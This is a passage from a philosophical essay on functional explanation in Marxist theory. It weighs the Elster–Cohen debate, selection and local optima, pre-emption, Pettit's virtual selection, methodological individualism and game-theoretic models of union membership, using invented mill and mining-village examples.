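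This argument is strong when the feedback is quick and weaker when it is slow. Apple trees grow wood for years before they bear fruit, yet natural selection still produced them because it depends on how many offspring a tree leaves over its whole life. Similarly, if poor states collapsed and rich ones lasted, but only over half a century or so, a policy that lost money for five years and made money for forty could spread without anyone planning it. Parliament in 1847 got feedback much faster, because owners who lost money could write to their member that month, and some sat in the Commons themselves.

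Elster concluded that an appeal to long-run interests requires someone who has the long run in mind, since only a being with intentions can accept a loss now in order to gain more later. Marxists who keep the explanation without finding such a person end up assuming a conspiracy without evidence of one.

In his articles on English politics, as Elster reads them in Roemer's collection, Marx does identify people with intentions. Marx held that aristocratic landowners ran the government and that the capitalists did not want to replace them, because the workers would then have faced one enemy instead of two. The landowners knew this and could pursue their own aims, as long as they kept business prosperous enough to tax and did not provoke the capitalists into taking power. Elster compares saying that such a state must belong to the capitalists to saying that the goose that lays the golden eggs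 is the master of the farmer who keeps it alive. He thinks Marx's account commits him to a state with real independence, even though Marx tried to present it as serving the capitalist class.

This explains why the state so often helps capitalists, but it differs from the functional account in what it predicts. If the landowners had aims of their own, some of their policies should have cost the capitalists money that they never recovered.

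### Selection, planning and local optima

Blind selection can favour a practice that pays off slowly, but it does not easily lead from one practice to a better one when all the practices in between are worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mill's profit depends on the length of the working day. Each hour the owner cuts reduces output, but workers are fresh enough to run faster machines only once the day is down to about eleven hours.

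| Working day | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| 14 hours | £100 |
| 13 hours | £94 |
| 12 hours | £90 |
| 11 hours | £97 |
| 10 hours | £110 |

Now suppose the mill changes its working day by one hour a year and keeps the change only if profit rises. Starting at fourteen hours, it tries thirteen, loses £6 and goes back. Fourteen hours is a local optimum, meaning it is better than anything one step away, so the mill never reaches ten hours, the global optimum, which is the best arrangement of all.

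An owner who knew all the figures could do better. He would earn £94, £90 and £97 on the way down to ten hours, which is £19 less in total than if he had stayed at fourteen. He would then earn an extra £10 a year, putting him £1 ahead by the end of his second year at ten hours. He accepts three bad years because he expects good ones, and a process that keeps only immediate improvements has no equivalent of that expectation.

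Where such a process ends up depends partly on where it starts. If an epidemic cut the mill's working day to eleven hours, going back to twelve would lower profits and going on to ten would raise them, so the mill would settle at ten without anyone understanding why. Large accidental changes can have the same result. A mill owner might cut the day from fourteen hours to ten for religious reasons, and his neighbours might copy him when they saw his profits. The claim that blind selection stops at local optima therefore assumes that the changes are small.

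The figures may also change during the process. Elster compares social adaptation to shooting at a moving target. Someone acting intentionally can aim where the target will be, but an unguided process always moves towards where the target is now. If everyone knows that better machines will arrive next year, an owner can start shortening the working day before they come, while a process that responds only to this year's profits will start a year late.

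A Marxist who relies on selection can therefore conclude at most that no small change to the fourteen-hour day would have been more profitable. To claim that it was the best possible arrangement for capitalists, he needs evidence that someone had already tried the alternatives, whether deliberately or by lucky accident.

### Effects that people intend

The toll bridge fails two of Elster's five conditions, because the townspeople know that the bridge brings trade and repair it partly for that reason. But it seems odd to say that the trade explains the bridge's survival only if nobody in the town has noticed the connection.

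Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call the insistence on unintended and unrecognised effects "an enormous mistake". They argue that a practice rarely goes on for long without anyone noticing what it does, so very few explanations could meet Elster's standard. Merton's idea of a latent function was already unclear, since he applied it to effects that were unanticipated, unofficial or merely undisclosed. In his study of the "political machine", a party organisation that gives people help and favours outside official channels, the people involved are aware of the consequences of what they do.

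Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa also argue that Elster's own conditions lead to the irrefutability he complained about. If a benefit has to be hidden from everyone, a theorist can explain away the lack of evidence for it, and can easily speculate that the people who benefit have a secret agenda. They think this helped persuade a generation of sociologists that functional explanations were much like conspiracy theories.

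They propose to ask instead for a history of selection, which shows how the effects of a practice led people to copy it or keep it. People's intentions matter mainly at an earlier stage, when they create the variants that are later selected or dropped. For example, the inventors of air-filled bicycle tyres made the first ones to reduce vibration, but manufacturers later won over other customers by presenting the tyres as a way to go faster, and this appeal helps explain why so many people ended up riding on them. An amulet against ghosts is an even clearer case. Its makers intend it to keep ghosts away, but it has never done so, so that effect cannot explain why people still make amulets.

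Without Elster's restriction, though, one might count an explanation as functional whenever people did something because they expected to benefit. Wright warns against this in the University of Wisconsin–Madison comments, where he criticises the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe for treating anticipated and actual consequences alike.

We can keep this distinction without requiring anyone to be ignorant if we ask whether the practice would continue once the effect stopped. If trade across the bridge ended, the town would have no tolls and could not pay for repairs, whatever the townspeople had intended. People go on making amulets even though amulets have never stopped a ghost. This test relies only on the feedback condition.

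Wright also thinks it would probably be too strong to insist that deliberate action plays no role in functional explanation. When he discusses social norms, he suggests that an explanation should include how people search for a new norm when the old one has bad consequences. Such searching can speed up selection without replacing it. An owner of several mills might suspect that tired workers spoil a lot of cloth and try a ten-hour day at one mill, rather than wait for an epidemic to shorten the day. But whether the ten-hour day spreads to other mills depends on what happens to his profits, not on his suspicion. If he had tried twelve hours, he would have lost £10 and probably gone back to fourteen.

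## Whether a functional explanation can stand before its mechanism is known

Elster thought that before we believe a practice's usefulness explains it, we have to find the mechanism, meaning the process that leads from the usefulness to the practice. Cohen agreed that there has to be a mechanism but denied that we have to know what it is. In *Réplica a "marxismo funcionalismo y teoría de juegos" de Elster*, the Spanish translation of his 1982 reply, Cohen (1986) accepts that people's actions are the immediate causes of social change. He adds that historical materialism would be dead if nobody could, even in principle, connect Marx's functional explanations to action.

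### Cohen's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can know that one thing explains another without knowing how.
2. There are two ways to support an explanation. One is to trace the process in the case at hand, and the other is to compare that case with others.
3. Functional explanations are like other explanations in both respects.
4. So comparisons can justify a functional explanation whose mechanism nobody knows.

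Cohen's example for the first premise is a child who knows that a match is burning because someone struck it. The child has never heard of oxygen and does not know that friction produces heat, but still has the right explanation.

To support the second premise, Cohen imagines that he and Elster have dinner at a country house and find a body in the library the next morning. They suspect something the dead man ate. They could cut him open and look for poison, which is like what Elster demands of functional explanations. Or they could find out what each guest ate and who fell ill. If everyone who had the soup is ill and everyone who had the melon is well, they have good reason to blame the soup before they know what was in it.

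The third premise rests on the history of biology. Before Darwin, nobody had a good account of how the usefulness of a giraffe's long neck could lead to giraffes having one. Lamarck offered an account, but it was a bad one. Cohen thought that even then, the amount of evidence that animals suit their surroundings justified the belief that they have useful features because those features are useful, but Elster disagreed.

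This example is harder to judge than the match. Many naturalists took the evidence to show that God had designed animals, which would also explain how usefulness leads to useful organs. Cohen can reply that the evidence supported the belief they shared with Darwin, that useful features exist because they are useful. But it supported some mistakes too. The skulls of young mammals have open seams that help the head through the birth canal, and some writers had admired the seams as an adaptation for birth. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles have the same seams, although they only have to get out of a broken egg. The shared belief was therefore unreliable in particular cases, though Darwin corrected this mistake by comparing species, which is the method Cohen recommends.

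Biologists today seem to want more than comparisons. According to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, evolutionary scientists think an abstract appeal to variation and selection can't adequately explain large evolutionary changes without at least a plausible mechanism. This standard is less strict than Elster's, which requires the actual mechanism in each social case, but stricter than Cohen's.

### What would count as evidence in a society

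Suppose a historian proposes that mining villages have choirs because a choir would hold the village together. Elster would want to know how this effect leads anyone to start or keep a choir. Cohen would accept the explanation without knowing this if, across a suitably varied range of villages, there was a choir wherever one would have this effect.

The historian has to work out where a choir would help without looking at which villages have one. A weekly rehearsal introduces people who might otherwise never meet in a village full of newcomers, but changes very little where most people are cousins. If choirs appear in villages of newcomers and not in villages of cousins, the explanation gains some support. If every village has a choir, choirs still appear wherever they would help, but the historian cannot see whether their usefulness affects which villages have them. The villages should also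 differ in religion, employer and period, so that the historian does not mistake the habits of one chapel for a general law.

The historian also needs a time limit for testing a consequence law. In a note to *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory*, Elster objected that Cohen's description of these laws leaves out time, which makes them too easy to confirm. A village without a choir might always get one next year. Cohen replied that the general form of an ordinary causal law, "whenever A occurs, B occurs", also leaves out time, and that particular laws specify it. A historian might say that a choir should appear within ten years of the pit's opening.

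Cohen did not think that Marxists had done this kind of work. He said that historical materialism was at best where natural history had been before Darwin, and he was not convinced that it had got even that far. He complained that many Marxists had not even shown that the institutions they discussed were useful to capitalism. Welfare services and the legal immunities of trade unions might help capitalism indirectly, but someone would have to argue for this carefully. Cohen and Elster therefore largely agreed about the quality of existing Marxist explanations.

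### Common causes and earlier causes

Elster raised two kinds of counterexample to the claim that a true consequence law is enough for an explanation. In one, a common cause makes an institution useful and also brings it about. Suppose that pits in remote valleys have to recruit miners from far away, and that most of the recruits are Welsh. A choir would help because the miners are strangers to one another, but they start one because, in this story, Welsh miners do so wherever they settle. The historian visits forty villages and finds a choir in every village of newcomers and in none of the others. The law holds, but the choirs' usefulness played no part in their founding.

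Cohen accepted that this could happen and said that he had made the same point in his book. He answered that ordinary causal laws have the same problem. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm, but low air pressure causes both. Scientists can test for a third factor, and he thought similar tests would work for consequence laws. Here, the historian could look for pits that recruited strangers from regions without choirs. If those villages have no choirs, the functional explanation is doubtful. If they have as many as the Welsh villages, Welsh habits cannot fully explain the choirs.

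This is a good reply, but the historian needs villages of newcomers who are not Welsh, and there may not be any. Comparisons are even harder to find for transitions from feudalism to capitalism, because there have been far fewer of those than there are mining villages. The historian also has to think of Welsh singing, which means guessing how choirs get started. An experimenter could avoid some of the guessing in a way that historians rarely can. She could toss a coin to decide which villages get a free weekly dance, where newcomers would meet, so that a choir would add little. She would have to make sure that the dances didn't use up the evenings when people would have sung. If the villages with dances still got as many choirs as the others, then usefulness probably isn't what produces choirs.

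In Elster's other kind of counterexample, the disposition could have produced the institution, but a different cause acts first. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Suppose that at Cohen's own dinner party, all but one of the guests who had the soup die at four in the morning. The exception is the man in the library, whom the butler smothered at midnight. The law that everyone who eats the soup dies is true, and this man ate it and died, but the soup did not kill him. Cohen would wrongly conclude from comparing the guests that the soup killed him, while Elster might find the real cause by examining the body.

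The same thing can happen with choirs. Suppose the consequence law is true because the miners' union usually organises a choir to make peace after a year or so of quarrels among the newcomers. In one village, the mine owner's wife loves Handel and founds a choir in the first month, so the union never needs to. A choir would have held this village together, and the village has one, as the law predicts, but it has one because the owner's wife loves Handel.

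More instances do not help with this problem. Forty more villages where the union founded the choir would make the law more certain, but would also make people more likely to make the mistake about this village. A law that was more precise about timing would help a little, since the man in the library died four hours too early for the soup to be the cause, and this choir appeared about a year too early for the union to be. But if the owner's wife had waited until the second year and announced her choir the day before the union met, the dates would fit. Someone would then have to look for the mechanism by reading her letters and the union's minutes.

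Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, holds that an explanation should specify the mechanism that ensures one thing happens rather than another. He adds that this requirement gives a simple way to deal with pre-emption.

Cohen's method can therefore support the general claim that usefulness tends to produce choirs, if enough comparisons are available. It is much weaker at explaining why a particular village has a choir. Marxists need both kinds of explanation, since they want to know why capitalism arose in England as well as whether economies in general change to suit technology.

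### Whether Elster asked too much

Ylikoski thinks Elster demanded mechanisms only of explanations he disliked, which would make the demand unfair. Elster let biologists give functional explanations without tracing the feedback in each case, because he thought the theory of natural selection guaranteed that there was some. But natural selection doesn't explain every trait, so the theory can't guarantee that it explains a particular one. Elster was also more lenient with ordinary causal explanations in social science, although a supposed cause can be as spurious as a supposed function. Ylikoski wants the same standard for all of these explanations. This removes the unfairness but doesn't help Cohen, because that standard still requires a mechanism that can be specified.

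The philosopher Allen Wood made a stronger complaint. He argued that Elster's objection in principle to functional explanation attacks a caricature of it, and that Elster also caricatured Marx's claims about purpose in history. Wood did not dispute Elster's view that the particular functional explanations Marx gave are defective. Elster replied at some length and rejected Wood's argument about functional explanation.

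Some of Elster's remarks do invite this complaint. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs (1986), in *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado*, points to a passage where Elster says functional analysis has no place in the social sciences because they have nothing like the theory of natural selection. But Van Parijs notes that in the same article Elster allows that competition between firms could support a functional explanation. In a footnote, Elster allows another possibility, that institutions keep changing until nothing presses them to change further. His considered view was the more moderate one that functional explanations could work but hardly any of the existing ones did.

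Van Parijs agrees with Elster that social scientists must supply a mechanism, but thinks they already have one in reinforcement. In reinforcement, a person or group keeps a habit because its results are satisfying, whereas in natural selection a trait spreads because the organisms or firms that have it outlast the others. Reinforcement requires someone to notice, however vaguely and occasionally, that the habit leads to the results. In a quarrelsome mining village, for instance, people might try a football club, then an evening school, then a choir, and stop looking when the quarrels become bearable. They may soon forget why they settled on the choir. This process would produce a slightly different pattern from the one Cohen's law predicts, because villages would keep the first pastime that worked well enough, and many would never try a choir.

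The mining villages also suggest why Schwartz might be right that Elster's view of explanation supports functional explanation better than Cohen's. On Cohen's view, an explanation is a law plus a matching case, so the owner's wife's choir has a good functional explanation, which is absurd. Elster requires an explanation to show how something came about. By that standard, the functional explanation fails in her village but succeeds in the villages where the union founded a choir to stop the quarrels. A Marxist who adopts Elster's standard can still give functional explanations, but only after doing the research to show how the thing being explained came about.

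*Two Qualms about Functionalist Marxism* (1990) makes two objections that do not depend on Elster. The first is that no explanation can have the structure Cohen describes. The second is that, even if some could, this structure would not help anyone understand the causal core of Marx's theory. The paper instead recommends a neglected approach by the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman. The second objection seems to me the more damaging for a historian, and the priority puzzle illustrates why. Under Cohen's schema, one can consistently say that law stabilises the economy and that the economy explains law. But a historian cannot learn from the schema what mill owners, judges and members of Parliament did to change the law.

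### Explaining why a practice would survive

The need for peace did not produce the owner's wife's choir, but if she had preferred painting, the union may have founded a choir a year later. The choir's usefulness would then be a standby cause, one that had no effect on what happened but made a choir likely whatever she did.

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2000) builds an alternative to both Cohen and Elster on causes of this kind. He had welcomed rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour by people's self-interested choices, partly because he shared Elster's doubts about functionalism. He came to think that he could not stably accept the first while rejecting the second. Outside economic life, people often act from habit or affection without calculating what they gain. A woman who visits her neighbour every Sunday may never think about the favours she gets in return, but she might start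 to if the visits became a burden. Her self-interest then explains why the visits would continue or stop under pressure, even though it does not prompt them now. Pettit calls a pattern's capacity to survive such disturbances its resilience. If rational-choice theorists may explain resilience by a benefit that affects behaviour only when the pattern is disturbed, functionalists may do so too.

His simplest illustration is a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, but they would send it back towards its line if someone knocked it sideways. They therefore explain why its course is resilient, though not why it started rolling or why it is going straight. Elster's method of tracing the actual process would miss this explanation, because the posts play no part in the ball's actual journey.

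Golf clubs are a social version of this. Suppose that people join a club because they like golf, and also make useful business contacts there. The contacts explain neither the club's founding nor, in ordinary years, its survival. But if the fees doubled, members who were thinking of leaving would realise how much business they would lose. They would stay, and some would recruit friends. Pettit calls this virtual selection, because the benefit would preserve the club if something threatened it but has not yet had to. The claim can be tested, since when fees rise, clubs whose members do business with one another should keep more members than clubs of retired people who enjoy golf just as much.

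Social stratification, the unequal distribution of income and prestige, is a more difficult case. The sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore argued in 1945 that it helps get able people into the most important jobs. Suppose they were right about this effect, and a government imposes equal pay on surgeons and hospital porters. After ten years there are too few surgeons, and patients suffer. Stratification is resilient because of its effect only if this shortage leads a person or organisation with the power to restore unequal pay to do so. A hospital free to set its own wages could offer surgeons more. If the law forbids that and the government does not care about the shortage, patients will go on suffering and pay will stay equal.

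The golf club members who would lose business can also keep the club going by paying their fees. A shortage of surgeons harms "society", but society as a whole cannot act to raise their pay. If the surgeons themselves campaigned successfully for higher pay, stratification would return, but it would do so because it benefits surgeons, and it might return just as quickly if there were plenty of them.

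Even real resilience need not involve a function. Van Parijs gives the example of an irregular stone on a beach with one broad, flat side. Waves easily move it from any other position, so it usually ends up on the flat side and stays there. Nobody would say that it lies that way because of some benefit. He also mentions a man whose obesity keeps him from exercising, which keeps him obese. It would be odd to call preventing exercise the function of his obesity. A defender of virtual selection therefore has to show that losing the benefit would trigger the recovery, as losing business does in the golf club.

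If no one has ever threatened a practice, there may also be no record of what would happen if someone did. A sociologist can say of any harmless custom that people would defend it if they had to, but the claim goes untested until someone tries to abolish the custom. The best evidence comes from places where fees rose or a government equalised pay.

### Histories of selection and abstract models

In demanding a mechanism, Elster might want either a plausible account of how an effect could sustain its cause or evidence that it did so in the case at hand. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa draw a helpful distinction between a history of selection, which explains why an actual practice exists, and an abstract model, which explains why a practice of some general type would have emerged in many different circumstances. The model, which they call an "isolated causal mechanism", leaves out most of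 the history to make the causes clear.

One of their examples of the second type is the origin of conventions, which driving can illustrate. A hundred drivers live on an island without traffic laws. Sixty keep left, forty keep right, and all want to avoid crashes. A driver who keeps right meets more people keeping left than right, so she has a reason to switch. That reason gets stronger as others switch, until everyone keeps left. If sixty had started on the right, everyone would have ended up there. The model explains why the island gets some rule, but explaining why the rule is to keep left also requires the historical fact that most drivers already did.

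Elster's account of how upward mobility could strengthen a ruling class is closer to a model than to a history, because he gave no evidence that the loop had operated anywhere. Even a very plausible model cannot rule out pre-emption. A historian might explain convincingly how quarrels among miners lead unions to found choirs, and still be wrong about the village with the owner's wife. Settling the matter requires evidence about that village, such as the date of her first rehearsal.

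Both kinds of account explain why something is there. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa contrast this with explaining how something works. If someone uses a table knife to tighten a screw, that is the knife's role at that moment, but it is not why people make table knives. Similarly, a sociologist can describe what each official does in an efficient bureaucracy without explaining why bureaucracies exist. They point out that Max Weber both described the rules, ranks and careers that make a bureaucracy efficient and argued that bureaucracies spread because they were more efficient than the alternatives.

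Their typology has a fourth kind of argument, about goal-directed behaviour, which corrects its errors and can reach the same goal by different routes. This complicates claims about resilience. If the choir closes and the miners immediately start a brass band, their friendship is resilient but the choir was not. The need for company explains why they share a pastime, but not why that pastime was singing.

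### Origin, spread, persistence and resilience

An explanation of why a practice exists can answer four different questions. Ylikoski discusses an example that helps to distinguish them, the political scientist Morris Fiorina's account of how the American federal bureaucracy grew. Voters who have trouble with a government bureau ask their member of Congress for help. Congress controls the bureau's budget, so the bureau listens, and the grateful voters re-elect the member. Members who spend their time on such favours have less left for writing detailed laws and supervising the bureaus, so they leave more decisions to the officials. The bureaus grow, more voters have trouble with them, and members have more favours to do. None of the members need intend the bureaucracy to grow. If they noticed the connection, they might speed up the process, but it would work the same way.

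| Question | Asked about the bureaus | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Why did Congress create this bureau? | The causes and intentions at work at the time |
| Spread | Why did bureaus with wide powers become more common? | A history of selection or copying |
| Persistence | Why does this bureau still have its powers? | A feedback loop that is now operating |
| Resilience | Would it keep or regain them if someone took them away? | A process that would restore them, even if it is now idle |

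Fiorina's loop can explain spread and persistence but not origin, since voters cannot complain about a bureau that does not yet exist. Ylikoski says this is true of functional explanations generally. Natural selection does not explain why a mutation first occurred, only why it became more common and lasted. Cohen's consequence laws are also supposed to explain why an institution occurs in the first place. For that, the fact that an institution would be useful has to influence someone before the institution exists, perhaps a planner who foresees the benefit.

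Questions about spread and persistence also need a comparison. A biologist explains why one variant did better than the others that were present, and Ylikoski sees no reason to demand more of social scientists. Fiorina's account might explain why bureaus with wide powers did better than bureaus with narrow ones, without showing that wide powers were the best possible arrangement for members of Congress. If two arrangements won the same number of votes, the votes could not explain why Congress has one rather than the other, and a historian would have to look for some accident in the past.

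Whether the bureaus are resilient depends on what would happen if a reforming president persuaded Congress to cut their powers. Members would soon have fewer favours to do, which would hurt those with narrow majorities at the next election. They would then have a reason to restore the bureaus' powers and, unlike the patients waiting for a surgeon, the votes to do it.

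## Whether social explanation must reach individuals

Elster demanded that anyone who explains an institution by its effects show a mechanism, and that the parts of the mechanism be individual people. He tended to make both demands at once, as in *Making Sense of Marx*, where explaining something means opening a black box and finding people's desires and beliefs inside. But a mechanism can have parts other than individuals. Suppose a railway company closes a branch line, the town's gasworks runs out of coal, and the cotton mill, which needs gaslight for its evening shift, moves away. Each event causes the next, and there are no individuals in the account. Elster would call it shorthand for a longer account about directors, stokers and mill owners. Someone could agree that the longer account exists and still think that the short one explains why the mill left.

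### What Elster's individualism allows

The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, in *How To Make No Sense of Marx* (1989), quotes Elster's statement of methodological individualism, that all social phenomena are "in principle explicable in ways that only involve individuals". The words "in principle" mean that a historian can still write that a firm cut wages or that a union called a strike, as long as a longer account of what particular people did could replace the sentence.

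Elster's doctrine does not assume that people are selfish, or even rational. It allows explanations to refer to relations between people and to people's beliefs about groups. Capitalists may fear the working class without fearing any particular worker, so describing their feelings about individual workers would not capture that fear. But Elster thinks the claim that the working class threatens the capitalists' profits can be restated as a complicated claim about what individual workers might do.

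Institutions seem harder to explain through individuals alone. In *Interrogations #5* (2004), Nichter and other graduate students in Erik Olin Wright's seminar looked for counterexamples, and one suggested American presidential elections. The candidate with fewer votes can win, so adding up individual votes does not explain the result without the electoral rules. Wright thought Elster could answer that a constitutional rule affects an election only if people believe that others will enforce it, and act on that belief. In some countries nobody does, and the rule has no effect.

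Elster rules out explanations that give "capital" interests or actions beyond those of the capitalists. Mandel rejects most of Elster's book but agrees with him on this point. His objection is that social conditions force people to act in certain ways. A mill owner who faces price competition has to treat wages as a cost to cut, whatever he thinks about public health or his workers' immortal souls, unless he doesn't mind going bankrupt.

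This is true, but Elster can accept it. Competition affects the mill owner through customers who buy their cloth elsewhere and a banker who refuses him a loan, and the doctrine allows for such relations between individuals. Mandel's example counts against atomism, the more extreme view that only what goes on inside each person can explain anything.

### Why Elster wanted individuals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Elster's attack was forceful mainly because Marxists had overlooked problems of collective action, in which people who share an interest have no reason to act on it. Its example is the claim that capitalists keep a "reserve army" of unemployed workers in order to hold wages down.

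Suppose, with invented figures, that a mill owner could hire ten more spinners, each of whom would bring in twelve shillings a week and cost ten. Turning them away would cost him a pound (twenty shillings) a week. Their unemployment might lower the weekly wage of each of the town's five thousand mill workers by a penny. The owners together would then save over twenty pounds a week, but this owner, who employs a hundred, would save only about eight shillings. He should therefore hire the spinners, and so should every other owner in his position. Unemployment may still be good for capitalists as a class, but that doesn't give any of them a reason to create it.

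Looking at individuals can also reveal a common cause, like the one behind the Welsh choirs. In Roemer's collection, Elster takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne. Poor people in antiquity often accepted their low position, and they did so in just those very unequal societies where their acceptance was useful to their rulers. On Veyne's account, people who could not change their position made it easier to bear by coming to think it was right. Severe inequality caused their resignation and also made it useful to the rulers. A historian who asked how a poor man came to accept his position would notice that the rulers had done nothing to persuade him.

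Elster argues more generally that an explanation is less likely to be wrong when the gap between cause and effect is smaller. Even if a law connects a change in 1800 with a result in 1850, something else could have produced the result in the meantime. Tracing a continuous chain of causes from one to the other reduces this risk.

But this is a reason for having more links, and the links need not be people. Mark Cooper, another student in Nichter's class, pointed out that moving from societies to individuals does not in itself shorten the time between cause and effect. A man's childhood may explain how he votes at fifty, and that explanation has a gap of forty years even though it is entirely about an individual. The gaps in the story about the branch line are only a few weeks long, although it includes no individuals.

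In his essay in Roemer's collection, Elster came close to conceding that a social explanation can improve without getting closer to individuals. He had once thought that the only way to improve a functional explanation was to show the actual feedback, but he changed his mind because of his own example of upward mobility. Someone who knows only that mobility occurs when it would bring prosperity can improve the explanation by adding that prosperity brings legitimacy, even without knowing how legitimacy leads to more mobility. The added detail is still about the regime, since prosperity and legitimacy are both properties of a regime.

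Those who want explanations to reach individuals must also say why they should stop there and not continue down to brain cells. Max Weber's answer was that we can understand an action by grasping the person's reasons for it, which we cannot do with a cell. This is a good reason to be interested in people, but it doesn't show that explanations at other levels fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the fall in violent crime in the United States in the 1990s. New York and San Francisco had similar declines despite very different policing, which counts against explaining the fall by policing. If it turned out that crime fell because there were fewer young men, that would be a discovery even if nobody knew the offenders' reasons.

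So a mechanism does not have to consist of individuals. But Elster was right to ask about individuals in the reserve-army example, because that explanation needs mill owners to turn away workers they could profitably hire. Explaining falling crime by a shortage of young men does not need anyone to act so strangely. It seems reasonable to insist on an explanation in terms of individuals when a claim about a group requires its members to do something they have good reason not to do.

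### Game theory and the decision to join a union

Elster proposes replacing functional explanation with game theory. Its central idea is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each person's choice is the best reply to everyone else's. His best example against functional explanation is Marx's account of trade unions. Marx wrote that unions fought over wages but were also, "unconsciously to themselves", becoming centres for organising the working class. Elster suspects that Marx thought he had explained what unions do once he had shown that the revolution needed them, but this does not explain why any worker would join one.

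Suppose a mill has five hundred workers. If most of them join a union, every worker gets a rise of five shillings a week, member or not. Joining costs two shillings a week, counting the dues and the risk of dismissal. Mary is one of the workers, and whether she joins hardly affects the union's chance of success. The table gives her weekly gain in shillings.

| | Most others join | Few others join |
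|---|---|---|
| Mary joins | 3 | −2 |
| Mary stays out | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, Mary is two shillings better off if she stays out. The same is true for each of the others, so nobody joins and nobody gets a rise, although each would have gained three shillings if all had joined. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off.

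Since unions do exist, something must be missing from the table. Elster considers three possibilities and recommends trying them in order, so that a theorist gives up the assumption of selfishness only when it fails, and the assumption of rationality only as a last resort.

The workers may be selfish but expect to deal with one another for years. If Mary's leaving would lead the others to give up on the union, she would gain two shillings a week this year and lose three a week in every later year. This gives her a reason to stay only if nobody knows when the arrangement will end. If everyone knows that the mill will close in 1850, nobody has a reason to pay dues in the last year. Since dues will stop that year anyway, nobody has a reason to pay the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

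Or the workers may care about one another. Mary might feel more than three shillings' worth of shame at taking a rise that her friends had paid for. Staying out while the others join would then be worth less than two shillings to her, and joining them would be worth three, so she would rather join. She still wouldn't want to join if few others did. Elster calls this an Assurance Game because each worker will join if she is assured that the rest will. The workers therefore need to know how the others feel, and working side by side may both lead them to care about one another and show them how the others feel.

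Finally, workers may be somewhat irrational. A worker who thinks of herself as typical of her class may feel that by joining she somehow makes the others join. Elster finds the same kind of thinking in a Baptist letter of 1770, according to which anyone who wanted to come to Christ need not fear being outside God's elect, because only the elect would want to.

Elster proposes a test to separate the first two explanations. If workers stick together even when they know the date on which their dealings will end, long-term self-interest cannot explain it. But he reports experiments in which people co-operated for most of a very long Prisoner's Dilemma, despite knowing when it would stop. He thinks they didn't take the distant end into account. So the workers' behaviour before a known closing date might show solidarity or only short-sightedness. It would be more informative to see whether they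 kept paying their dues in the final weeks.

### Where game theory runs out

The table makes a vague claim about class interest precise enough to be shown wrong, which is an advantage over the explanations Elster criticised. But individualism does not require game theory, and one of his own examples is individualist without using it.

When wages rise, inventors seem to concentrate on machines that save labour. Some Marxists explain this by its benefit to capital, since such machines reduce demand for labour and so bring wages down again. Elster replies that capitalists never met to choose this direction for technology. Economists used to say instead that each firm looks for ways to save on labour because labour has become expensive. W. E. G. Salter pointed out that this does not follow. A firm will first use more machinery of the kinds it already knows. After that, a pound saved on machinery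 is worth as much as a pound saved on wages, so the firm has no reason to prefer inventions that save labour.

A firm might have a reason to steer its research towards saving labour if it expected wages to keep rising. But wages will keep rising only if other firms do not mechanise, and equally rational firms will reason the same way. Each firm should pursue labour-saving research only if the others don't, and game theory cannot determine which of them will do so. Elster falls back on causal explanations, such as the possibility that managers pay attention to whatever has recently become more expensive. These explanations still refer to individuals, but they no longer treat individuals' choices as strategic.

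Some game theory also has the fault that Elster finds in functional explanation. Elster uses models of coalitions, which predict how much each member will receive, to study how a capitalist might divide his workers. He admits that these models assume collective rationality and do not describe the bargaining that would lead to the result. In a note, he makes a similar complaint about economists who assume that a market will reach equilibrium without showing how.

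*Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) is much harsher. It argues that game theory has predicted successfully only in situations that are already nearly games, such as online poker and auctions, and that its models of large social changes are as far from the evidence as the Marxism they were supposed to replace. That is too sweeping for the union table, which does predict that unions will be easier to form where workers know one another well, but nobody can assign shilling values to the choices that ended feudalism.

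### Cohen's reply

Cohen shared the interest in individuals. *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* quotes his 2000 introduction to a new edition of *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, where he says that the behaviour of individuals is "where the action is, in the final analysis", and calls his commitment to this kind of analysis absolute. In conversation with Wright, he apparently went further than Elster and argued that a relation between two people consists only of each person acting on their own states of mind, which the other's actions affect.

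Cohen objected that game theory doesn't address the main subject of Marx's theory. It can explain how workers and owners fight, why one side forms an alliance, and why a strike collapses, but someone must first specify the payoffs. Mary needs a wage because she owns no spindles, and the owner can afford the rise because his machines are productive. These facts about the relations and forces of production were in place before anyone made a choice. He thought the theory's central claims concern how such facts change over the centuries, including why wage workers and mill owners replaced serfs and lords as the opposing players.

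Carling's *In Defence of Rational Choice* distinguishes special theories, which take a society's property relations as given and explain how people will behave, from a general theory, which explains why the society has those property relations. The union table belongs to a special theory, and Cohen's two primacy claims belong to a general one. A game theorist could also try to build a general theory, by treating the rules of ownership as something people fight over. Cohen's point that game theory leaves a question open does not show that his own answer is right. Brenner, for example, could accept Carling's distinction and still reject Cohen's general theory.

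One of Elster's defences of game theory also helps Cohen. Marxists complained that game theory takes people's desires as given, when a social theory ought to explain them. Elster agreed that explaining them would be desirable, but said this was no reason to refrain from analysis at a less fundamental level. Cohen could say the same in defence of explaining an institution by its usefulness before anyone has worked out how the one leads to the other. Elster would presumably reply that we know desires lead to actions but do not know that usefulness leads to institutions. His objection would then be that the connection lacks evidence, rather than that the explanation stops short of the deepest level.

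### Types and tokens

In 1987 the philosophers Andrew Levine and Elliott Sober, together with Wright, argued that individualism would fail even if individuals made up everything in society. They relied on the distinction between tokens, which are particular things or events, and types, which are kinds of things or events. For example, one cotton mill's survival through the slump of 1842 is a token of a type, the survival of firms.

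Three mills might survive for different reasons. One has a careful foreman who wastes very little cotton, another buys coal below the market price from the owner's brother-in-law, and the third makes a striped cloth that has become fashionable in Brazil. In each case, what certain people do and want explains why the mill survives, and Levine, Sober and Wright do not object to that explanation. But the general reason some firms outlast others is that they are more profitable, and the foreman, the brother-in-law and the Brazilian customers have nothing in common except that they make a mill profitable.

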